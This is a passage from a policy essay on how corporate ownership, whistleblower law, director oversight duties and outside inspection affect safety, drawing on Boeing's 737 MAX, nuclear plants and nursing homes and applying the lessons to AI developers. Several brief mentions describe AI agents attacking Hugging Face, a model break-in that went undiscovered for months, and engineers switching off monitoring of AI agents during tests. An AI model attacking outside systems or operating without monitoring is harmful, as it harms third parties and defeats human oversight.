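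No court is known to have enforced the duty, and Weiss found no such suit in Delaware. This is not very surprising, since the few listed PBCs, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and have had less reason to choose between large profits and public safety. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

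The duty may protect cautious directors more than it restrains careless ones. Gadinis gives the example of Musk's bid for Twitter, which was so high that Twitter's directors would have broken their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to run the company. If a bidder for an AI company organized as a PBC offered a large premium but planned to stop testing its models, the directors could count the danger to the public as a reason to refuse.

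Anthropic's trust is supposed to make sure that the board strikes the right balance, but it needs the approval of the board's nominating committee to fill the fourth seat, which would give it a majority. It also needs the committee's approval to remove the fourth director. The founders will probably control the committee, according to Boston 25 News. Gadinis thinks the trust can hold Anthropic accountable only up to a point.

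Shareholders can also sue directors for ignoring serious dangers, as Boeing's did after two crashes of its 737 MAX.

### Employees who report a danger

Investors can't sue over a false safety claim if nobody outside the company knows it is false. Employees are often the first to find out, and they risk their jobs if they report it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. The report can go to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. It offers them a reward of 10% to 30% of the money collected when the penalties exceed $1 million.

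Both laws cover securities violations, so an employee who reports a dangerous model may get no protection from either if the company has told investors the truth about the model or said nothing about it. SB 53 fills part of this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

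Suppose an engineer discovers that the company has switched off the monitoring of its AI agents during half of their tests.

| Her situation | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| The company told investors that it monitors every test, and she tells her manager | Neither federal law protects her | Sarbanes-Oxley protects her |
| The company told investors that it monitors every test, and she tells the SEC | Dodd-Frank protects her | Both federal laws protect her |
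| The company told investors nothing, she works on catastrophic risks, and she reasonably fears one | SB 53 protects her | SB 53 protects her |
| The company told investors nothing, and she fears an attack that would cost a town $200 million | None of the three laws clearly protects her | None of the three laws clearly protects her |

A listing therefore helps her most in the first case, which is probably the most common, since people tend to raise a problem with their manager before they call a regulator. It doesn't help her in the last case, although $200 million would be a disaster for the town. Other state laws might protect her if switching off the monitoring was illegal.

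SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers and to pass the reports to directors at least every quarter. This could help a board that does not trust what its chief executive tells it, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. But a quarterly report could easily arrive after a release.

Employees may also keep quiet to protect their shares. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became publicly known. Once a company is listed and the lock-up has ended, employees can sell their earned shares on the exchange without the company arranging a buyer, so the company has less power to silence them. But employees who still hold shares can lose money by reporting a danger, because the report may lower the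 share price.

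## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing has no controlling founder. Its shares carry one vote each and belong to many funds and individuals, who can replace the board if enough of them agree. Public shareholders at Meta and Anthropic lack that power. Between October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

### An old plane with new engines

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to cut fuel use by up to 15%. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He preferred a new plane. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him of a large order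 with Airbus. By the end of August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines, and had commitments for 496 planes.

This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It cites an industry analyst's estimate that developing a new plane would have cost about $10 billion, compared with about $3 billion for a 737 with new engines.

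An updated 737 was also cheaper for airlines if their pilots could fly it without training in a simulator. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required such training. Southwest's first order was for 150 planes, so the discount would have cost Boeing $150 million.

### How the software caused the crashes

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the plane towards the ground, and could do so repeatedly.

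Some people at Boeing knew of the danger. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS.

In March 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft in the United States, agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the new version. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

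On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit realized what was wrong, and the crew cut the power to the tail surface and landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the same plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

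In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane, and the FAA followed on 13 March. American airlines could not fly it again until the FAA lifted the order 20 months later.

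### The evidence for financial pressure

Critics often point to Boeing's spending on share repurchases, in which a company buys back its own shares. In May 2019 the economist William Lazonick, whom the House committee cites, published figures showing that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on repurchases and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and early 2019. By the analyst's estimate, the repurchase money alone could have paid to develop four completely new planes.

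But Boeing chose to re-engine the 737 in 2011, before these repurchases began, so the repurchases did not use up money it needed for a new plane. They show that Boeing could have afforded more testing later and preferred to give the money to shareholders.

Executives' pay gave them a reason to keep costs down. In the years before the crashes, Boeing based their annual bonuses on free cash flow, earnings per share and revenue. Extra testing reduces free cash flow, while share buybacks increase earnings per share. For example, a company that earns $10 billion and has 600 million shares earns $16.67 a share. If it buys back 60 million shares, the same earnings come to $18.52 a share. Many listed companies use similar targets and never have a comparable disaster, so the bonus formula is weak evidence about the cause of the crashes.

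The evidence from inside the MAX program is better. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2013 they rejected an engineer's request for a backup speed indicator because it would add cost and might have led to simulator training. Employees agreed that year to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave the program's chief engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

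In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one type of testing and considered cutting another 11,000 hours of flight-test support and simulator work. If each hour cost $500, all these cuts would have saved $6.5 million, about half of the $12 million to $15 million that the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing made on each MAX. A company that was spending billions on repurchases did not need such small savings. Managers probably made the cuts because they had their own budgets and deadlines to meet.

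Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, warned its general manager in mid-2018 that pressure to produce planes was causing dangerous defects. He testified that when he said the military would stop production in such circumstances, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." His warning is good evidence of pressure in the factory, but MCAS was a design fault that perfect assembly would not have fixed.

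### Delegated certification and engineering error

The FAA lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether the company's planes meet federal rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee found that four of the employees who did these checks for the FAA knew about the test pilot's slow response, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. The rules did not require Boeing to share that test result.

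After the Lion Air crash, the FAA analyzed MCAS in detail for the first time. Its February 2019 draft review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. This suggests that the rules were too weak to stop a dangerous design, though it does not clear Boeing, which had kept important facts from the FAA.

Engineers also made mistakes that need no financial explanation. They assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would recognize a failure and correct it within seconds. The House committee concluded that Teal had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and if he did not understand the danger, he could not have knowingly traded safety for profit. Airlines and their suppliers made mistakes too. The sensor on the Lion Air plane was a refurbished part from a repair company whose license the FAA later revoked.

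These explanations overlap, because a hurried engineer makes more mistakes and a regulator that relies on the company's employees catches fewer of them. Nobody can know whether Boeing would still have connected MCAS to one sensor if it had not faced the deadlines. Pressure from shareholders is also hard to separate from pressure from customers, since a private or state-owned Boeing would still have received the call from American Airlines. A stock market listing alone cannot explain the crashes, because Airbus is also listed and its A320neo did not have a comparable pair.

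The case that financial interests influenced Boeing's decisions is strongest for pilot training. Boeing employees wrote that they wanted to avoid it, the company had promised a discount if training was required, and pilots who knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of surviving a sensor failure.

### The directors' duty of oversight

Delaware law makes directors responsible for supervising the company as well as for their decisions. The duty to supervise comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need.

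To win a *Caremark* claim, shareholders must prove that the directors either made no real effort to set up such a system or had one but knowingly ignored serious warnings. They must also prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. A director who studies the evidence and makes a terrible decision has not broken this duty.

Courts usually dismissed these claims early until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit involving the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died in 2015 after eating its ice cream, which was contaminated with listeria bacteria. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no committee on food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it and no regular time to discuss it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' suit proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only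 ice cream, and that following government rules at the factory did not excuse the board from overseeing food safety.

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety. A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. To bring it themselves, the shareholders had to show that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter fairly because they faced a substantial risk of liability. Zurn found that the shareholders had alleged enough on both versions of the *Caremark* claim.

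| What shareholders must show | What they alleged about Boeing's board |
|---|---|
| The directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system | No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers had no duty to report safety problems to the board |
| The directors knowingly ignored warnings | After the Lion Air crash, the board treated it mainly as a public relations problem, waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, made attendance optional and postponed an investigation |

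The directors received occasional reports from managers, but these were mostly about production and business matters. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the ruling in a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a disaster involving their company's product.

The shareholders built much of their case from Boeing's own documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets shareholders demand certain company records. If the minutes do not mention safety, a judge may infer that the board never discussed it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to document their supervision in records they can show to shareholders. Directors therefore have a reason to discuss safety, but also to fill the minutes with signs of concern. In 2025 Delaware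 limited the right mainly to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so shareholders may now find it harder to obtain the emails that would show whether that concern was real.

The ruling only allowed the case to continue. The two sides settled about two months later for $237.5 million, without the directors admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

### Who paid, and when

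The directors' insurers paid the entire $237.5 million settlement, so the directors paid nothing themselves. The money went to Boeing, less the lawyers' fees, and none of it went to the victims' families. The settlement was just over 1% of the nearly $19 billion that Boeing said in January 2020 the crashes had cost it. Companies usually buy their directors' insurance, so shareholders had probably paid the premiums.

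| Date | Consequence | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Regulators grounded the MAX | Boeing and the airlines |
| December 2019 | The board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg | Muilenburg, who left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits |
| January 2021 | Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA | Boeing |
| November 2021 | The directors settled the derivative suit | Their insurers |
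| September 2022 | The SEC imposed penalties for misleading investors about the MAX | Boeing ($200 million) and Muilenburg ($1 million) |

The $2.5 billion included $500 million for the victims' families and about $1.8 billion for airlines. Prosecutors charged one employee, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

Every consequence in the table came after the second crash. The 132 days between the crashes were the best chance to save the 157 people on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, and investors did not use it. Boeing's share price rose 15%, from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before the second crash. Investors may have blamed the airline or expected a quick repair. They did not know what Boeing's test pilot had found in 2012, and a lawsuit to obtain the company's records would probably have taken longer than 132 days.

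At Boeing's annual meeting seven weeks after the second crash, shareholders re-elected every director and rejected a proposal to stop one person from serving as both chief executive and chair. Equal voting rights gave them the power to remove the board, but most did not want to at that point.

Regulators were the only outsiders who could ground the plane immediately. The FAA could have done so after the Lion Air crash, and it had its own estimate of further crashes, but it waited until other countries had acted.

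### The new safety committee and the door plug

In 2019 Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee and removed Muilenburg as chair. The derivative settlement required Boeing to add a director with experience in safety or engineering, appoint an ombudsman for the employees who check planes on the FAA's behalf, and publish a safety report every year. These changes addressed the faults the shareholders had alleged.

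On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. All 177 people on board survived. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to open the panel for a repair and had not put them back. Pierson had warned about this factory in 2018. In 2025 the investigators blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise the workers adequately.

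The board's safety committee had existed for more than four years by then. It may have prevented other accidents, but it evidently could not ensure that workers followed basic procedures. Directors who meet a few times a year depend on workers to keep records and on managers to tell them when one is missing.

Regulators and Boeing's directors responded much faster than in 2018 because they had already seen two crashes. The FAA grounded similar planes the next day and later limited the number of MAXs that Boeing could build each month. Within three months, Boeing's chief executive announced that he would leave. Boeing also raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% of the annual bonus formula in its commercial aircraft business.

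### What carries over to an AI developer

Boeing's experience makes it harder to argue that AI companies would be safe if their founders gave up their extra votes. Boeing's shareholders had full voting rights, and they left the board in place after the 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. AI developers also face competitive pressure much like Boeing faced from Airbus, and their managers may likewise be tempted to describe a new danger as a small addition to something familiar.

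OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors have the *Caremark* duty too. Model safety is probably "mission critical" for both companies. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, so shareholders would struggle to claim that it had no reporting system at all. They would have to show that directors ignored clear warnings. The claim would probably fail if the directors had read the test results and discussed them for an hour before approving a dangerous model.

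Courts are also much readier to apply *Caremark* when a company breaks the law than when it takes a business risk that goes wrong. Boeing and Blue Bell worked under detailed federal safety rules. AI developers face far fewer such rules, so a judge might treat the release of a risky model as a business decision. Under California's SB 53, though, a board that knowingly let managers break the company's published safety rules would be in a weaker position than one that accepted a danger those rules did not cover.

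Boeing also needed a license to sell the MAX, while American AI developers do not need a comparable federal license to release a model. The FAA's failures show that licensing is not enough when the regulator relies on the company for its information, but the FAA could still ground every MAX in the country with a single order. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could make Anthropic take down two models at very short notice. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers faster than airlines can ground a fleet, though it cannot switch off stolen copies.

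Plane crashes are also easy to count. Investigators knew within hours that a MAX had crashed and how many people were on board, and flight recorders helped them find the cause. Two similar crashes of a new plane in less than five months were hard to dismiss as bad luck. OpenAI, by contrast, did not recognize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If a model helped a thousand criminals commit slightly more effective fraud, investigators might never trace any of it to the model, and directors could go on believing that the model was safe.

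## Ownership and safety in nuclear plants, care homes and factories

The Boeing case alone can't show how the 737 MAX would have turned out under different owners, but economists have compared nuclear plants, care homes and factories under different kinds of owners, often before and after a sale. Their results don't show that listed companies are generally safer than private ones, or the reverse.

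### Nuclear reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

For decades, regulated utilities owned the commercial reactors in the United States. Regulators let them charge prices based on their costs, so a badly run reactor did not hurt profits much. In the late 1990s many states began to open their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold or spun off about half of the reactors to companies that had to sell power at the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

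*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. If emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a drop of only 0.1 a year, because the other 0.3 would be counted as industry-wide improvement.

In a London School of Economics blog post, Hausman (2014) reported that four measures fell at the sold reactors relative to the others: malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. She concluded that safety had improved, but her estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

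Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods of earlier research. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Selling the plants may therefore not have made reactors safer, but neither study found that it made them more dangerous.

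Hausman's explanation is that accidents cost the new owners money. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day. If a malfunction shuts it for 30 days, the owner loses almost $29 million in sales and must pay for repairs. Such losses may have mattered less to a regulated utility. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, whose work Hausman cites, found that the sold reactors also produced more electricity, an increase of 10 percentage points. Good maintenance improved both safety and output, since a reactor that rarely breaks down generates more power.

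This incentive has limits. Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and an owner with limited liability would not pay the full cost of one. She also warned that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs, with no future profits to protect. Many of the utilities and many of the buyers were listed companies, so her study is better evidence about the effect of how owners earn their money than about the effect of public listing.

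### Inspectors, peers and insurers

Hausman thinks her result depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. According to the NRC, they visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks and watch the staff at work every day. If an owner postpones an important repair, an inspector has a good chance of noticing.

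The operators also inspect one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the not-for-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they recognized that a failure at one company would affect them all. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, regularly visit each plant and compare it with standards that often go beyond the law. They give the plant a numerical rating and a list of things to improve, and INPO later checks the corrections.

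If an operator ignores the findings, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the operator's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership. By 2007 it had never needed to, perhaps because suspension would make it harder for the operator to get insurance.

Operators that belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its members, let it read INPO's reports, which it checks for problems that might make a plant uninsurable. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) quotes a credit-rating agency as saying that NEIL provides almost all the property insurance for US nuclear utilities. A company that lost this cover would therefore have few alternatives. As INPO describes it, the reports bear on whether a company can get insurance at all. A premium that rose with every poor rating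 would also give the owner of a mediocre plant a reason to improve it.

INPO's reports are confidential, which may encourage operators to be frank but prevents the public from judging the plants for itself. In 2007 its board consisted entirely of executives from the companies it inspected. INPO points out that a typical plant had six automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and that by 2007 most had none. The NRC inspected the same plants throughout, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

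Neither body catches everything. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors and INPO evaluations, like every other plant in the country, but the lid of its reactor vessel was still damaged. In a 2002 report, INPO attributed the damage partly to a poor safety culture. INPO now follows plants more closely between visits by collecting data on individual components and on each plant's output over the month, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

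Bizet (2017) studied significant safety events at French nuclear plants and found evidence that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules better but did not make them take more care. A plant with new inspectors may therefore report more incidents without having become more dangerous.

### Private equity in factories and nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. When they buy a listed company, its shares stop trading and its managers no longer have to satisfy stock market investors every quarter.

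*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. It matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, then compared injuries in the four years before and after the purchase. Annual injuries at the bought-out workplaces fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the matched workplaces, or 11.1% to 15.0% of the earlier rate. For an average workplace of 448 employees, that is about three to five fewer injuries a year.

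Employers keep their own injury records, so the new owners might have recorded a smaller share of the injuries that occurred. To check, Cohn and colleagues examined surprise inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. Before the buyouts, inspectors found a serious violation in 33.1% of their visits. After the buyouts, that figure fell by a fifth to a third relative to similar workplaces, which suggests that safety did improve.

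The researchers also interviewed executives, who described closer monitoring and more attention to everyday operations. One said owners sometimes planned for earnings to fall in the first two years, and added, "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose large shareholders had traded frequently. This fits the idea that buyouts relieved managers of short-term pressure, though these companies may have differed in other ways.

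Injuries did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. If private equity firms were simply better at safety, we would expect injuries to fall there too. However, that sample was small. A more serious weakness is that buyers choose their targets and may have picked listed companies whose operations were about to improve anyway.

By contrast, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised patients' mortality by 11%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that means 11 more deaths. Private equity firms owned less than 1% of US skilled nursing facilities in 2005 and 9% in 2015, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research digest, *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021).

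Homes owned by private equity firms attracted healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made these owners look better than they were. Gupta and colleagues used individual patient records from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. They corrected for the difference in health with an instrumental variable, which is something that influences which home a patient enters but should not otherwise affect the patient's survival, such as how close the patient lives to a home.

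The estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home depends on the instrument, and it would be wrong if the instrument affected survival in some other way, for instance if people who lived near these homes had worse hospitals. But nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined, which gives a plausible reason for the extra deaths. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, had a slightly lower estimate of 10% and put the number of lives lost at 20,150 over 12 years.

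### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

A listed company's share price can fall sharply when its earnings miss analysts' forecasts. eBay's fell 22% when its fourth-quarter 2004 earnings were one cent below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager who expects to fall just short may postpone maintenance or ask employees to work faster to meet the forecast.

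Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether employees are injured more often when their companies are trying to meet earnings expectations. They matched companies' earnings with OSHA's injury records for 2002 to 2011. The sample contained 35,350 annual records from individual workplaces at 868 companies, according to Metroforensics (2017), a blog that reposted a summary of the research.

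OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with about one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. After the researchers allowed for other differences, injury rates were still 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat the forecast.

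Companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that only just met them. If the injuries were simply a result of companies struggling, those that missed should have had the most. Caskey and Ozel also linked the injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending that managers can easily postpone. These findings are correlations, since nobody assigned forecasts to companies at random.

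Analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies with more analysts had fewer injuries, especially if their internal governance was weak or few workers in their industry belonged to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts were present. The findings are compatible because an analyst who regularly asks about accidents can make a company safer, even though the same analyst's forecast may tempt managers to take risks in a quarter when they are about to miss it.

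As a listed company, Anthropic will face earnings forecasts and may be tempted to meet them by cutting safety tests or releasing models early. To guard against this, its board could check whether spending on safety tests falls, or releases come early, in quarters when earnings are close to the forecast.

### Pollution from listed and private companies

Greenhouse gases harm the whole world, so a polluter suffers very little of the harm it causes. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) uses emissions data from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for 2007 to 2016 to compare listed companies with independent private companies and with those owned by private equity firms.

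In the main estimates, an independent private company emitted 33% less than a comparable listed one (a difference of 0.399 in log emissions). In a separate set of data on the largest emitters, the gap was 72% (a log difference of 1.276). Independent companies were also less likely to receive EPA penalties. Companies owned by private equity firms rarely differed significantly from listed ones.

These results fit the theory of amoral drift, which Tallarita applied to OpenAI. But only 8.4% of the companies with emissions data were independent and private. Many of the private energy companies were cooperatives owned by their customers, so a startup's founders or venture capital investors may behave quite differently.

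The result also depends on adjusting for industry and other differences. Before this adjustment, listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue than independent private companies, possibly because private companies are more common in the most polluting industries. After it, the independent private companies emitted less on this measure too.

Among listed companies, those with larger boards and more shares held by mutual funds emitted less. Companies under greater earnings pressure, by one measure, emitted more on average, as did those that had promised executives generous payments for losing their jobs in a takeover. It is therefore not obvious that giving managers more security would counter short-term pressure, which weakens one argument for giving founders extra votes.

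### What the results depend on

The owner's reasons to care about the harm explain these results better than the stock market does.

| Comparison | Difference in harm | Cost of the harm to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors sold into competitive markets, compared with those utilities kept | No increase, and perhaps a decrease | High, because a shutdown stops sales |
| Workplaces after private equity firms bought listed companies | 11–15% fewer injuries | Moderate: lost working time, fines and lawsuits |
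| Nursing homes that private equity firms owned, compared with others | 11% higher mortality | Probably low in many cases |
| Listed companies that just met forecasts, compared with other listed companies | 5–15% higher injury rates | Moderate, but partly after the quarter has ended |
| Independent private companies, compared with listed ones | 33% lower emissions | Very low |

Harm is easier to ignore when nobody can see who caused it. Everyone at a reactor knows when it has shut down, and a factory manager knows when a machine has crushed somebody's hand. But when a frail patient dies in a nursing home, the family may never learn whether another nurse on the night shift would have saved her. When an AI model helps many criminals slightly, the harm is similarly hard to trace. Even a break-in by a model can go unnoticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one.

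Pollution is an exception. Polluting costs a company little whoever owns it, yet independent private companies emitted less. Some of their owners may have been willing to give up profit for the climate, as the theory of amoral drift predicts. Shive and Forster could not rule out that these companies just ran their plants more efficiently.

Debt probably makes matters worse, because a company must pay its lenders before spending on safety. After private equity firms bought nursing homes, interest payments rose by about 325% and cash fell by about 38%, according to a summary of the 2021 version of the research by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a campaign group. But buyouts of listed companies usually involve heavy debt too, and injuries at those companies fell on average. They fell less where the new owners had borrowed more, although Cohn and colleagues had limited data on this. Anthropic's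 computing contracts would similarly limit its other spending if its revenue fell.

Outside inspection probably helps, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Every US reactor had resident inspectors, so Hausman could not compare plants with and without them. Nursing homes had to meet care standards, yet compliance still declined under private equity. An inspector on site every day can notice that a repair hasn't been made before it causes an accident, but OSHA makes only about 100,000 inspections a year nationwide, so most workplaces can go a long time without one.

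The studies also mainly measure frequent, fairly small harms. In 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. Cohn and colleagues recount that managers had removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years. Counting cuts and sprained backs would have given little warning of the explosion. Similarly, an AI company could reduce its everyday security incidents and still release a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

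### Inspectors and auditors for AI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would be the nearest thing AI developers have to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. But those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can close a plant, while the evaluators would be there because the companies agreed to have them.

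Suppose an evaluator discovers, three days before a model's planned release, that engineers have switched off the monitoring in half of its tests. If she can tell only the managers who planned the release, they can go ahead anyway. At OpenAI, her report would be far more useful if she could take it directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. At Anthropic, the best recipients might be the board's safety and risk committee and the trust, though they have less power to stop one.

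Outsiders can find faults that a company has missed, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, but neither had verified OpenAI's repairs. INPO does check corrections itself. AI companies could copy this fairly cheaply by inviting the same evaluators back after every important repair.

If the French results also apply to AI, embedded evaluators will at first increase the number of incidents that companies report. Investors might mistake this for a decline in safety and punish the most open company. It would help if all the large developers admitted evaluators at about the same time and reported incidents in the same way.

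Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House accord on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A board committee may be of limited use by itself, since Boeing's safety committee had existed for more than four years when the door plug blew out. An auditor could give such a committee information that does not come from managers, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays may go easy on it to keep the contract.

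From 2028, Illinois will require audits of the AI developers its law covers. Those developers will no longer be able to decline an audit because they are busy or expect a bad result, as they could under a voluntary promise. Until then, the companies with the most to hide can most easily avoid inspection. The length of an audit will also matter. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes released models only weeks apart, so an audit that takes six months could describe a model that customers no longer use.

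AI developers have no equivalent of INPO's peer inspections. They have some of the same reasons as nuclear operators to want them, since an attack by one company's model could bring strict new rules for all of them. But an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic might see research worth billions of dollars to her employer. INPO forbids its members to use what they learn for commercial advantage, but a similar rule would be harder to enforce on inspectors who take ideas back to a rival laboratory. Recently retired staff might be safer inspectors, provided they no longer owned shares in any of the companies.

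No insurer yet bases its terms on findings from the evaluators, the accord's auditor or the Illinois audits. Insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, as Anthropic has warned, but they could cover smaller disasters. If the accord's six signatories each put $5 billion into a shared fund, the resulting $30 billion could cover an attack that did $200 million of damage to a town's hospitals and power supply. The contributors would have a reason to inspect one another, because each would pay for the others' mistakes.

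Higher insurance premiums alone might not change developers' behaviour much. If a developer with a good safety rating paid 1% a year for $10 billion of cover and one with a poor rating paid 3%, the difference would be $200 million a year, or about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Delaying a new model by a month could easily cost more.

Losing insurance altogether would be a greater threat, but only to a company that needs it. An AI developer can release a model without insurance unless someone requires it. Lenders, cloud suppliers or large customers could require it in their contracts, and a state could add the requirement to its audit law.

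## Foundation owners and mission boards: Novo Nordisk, Hershey and Ben & Jerry's

The OpenAI Foundation has held its present powers only since October 2025, and Anthropic listed a year later. Other companies have had similar structures for decades. A foundation controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, and a charitable trust controls the American chocolate company Hershey. When the founders of Ben & Jerry's sold the ice cream maker in 2000, they secured an independent board to protect its social mission.

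### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

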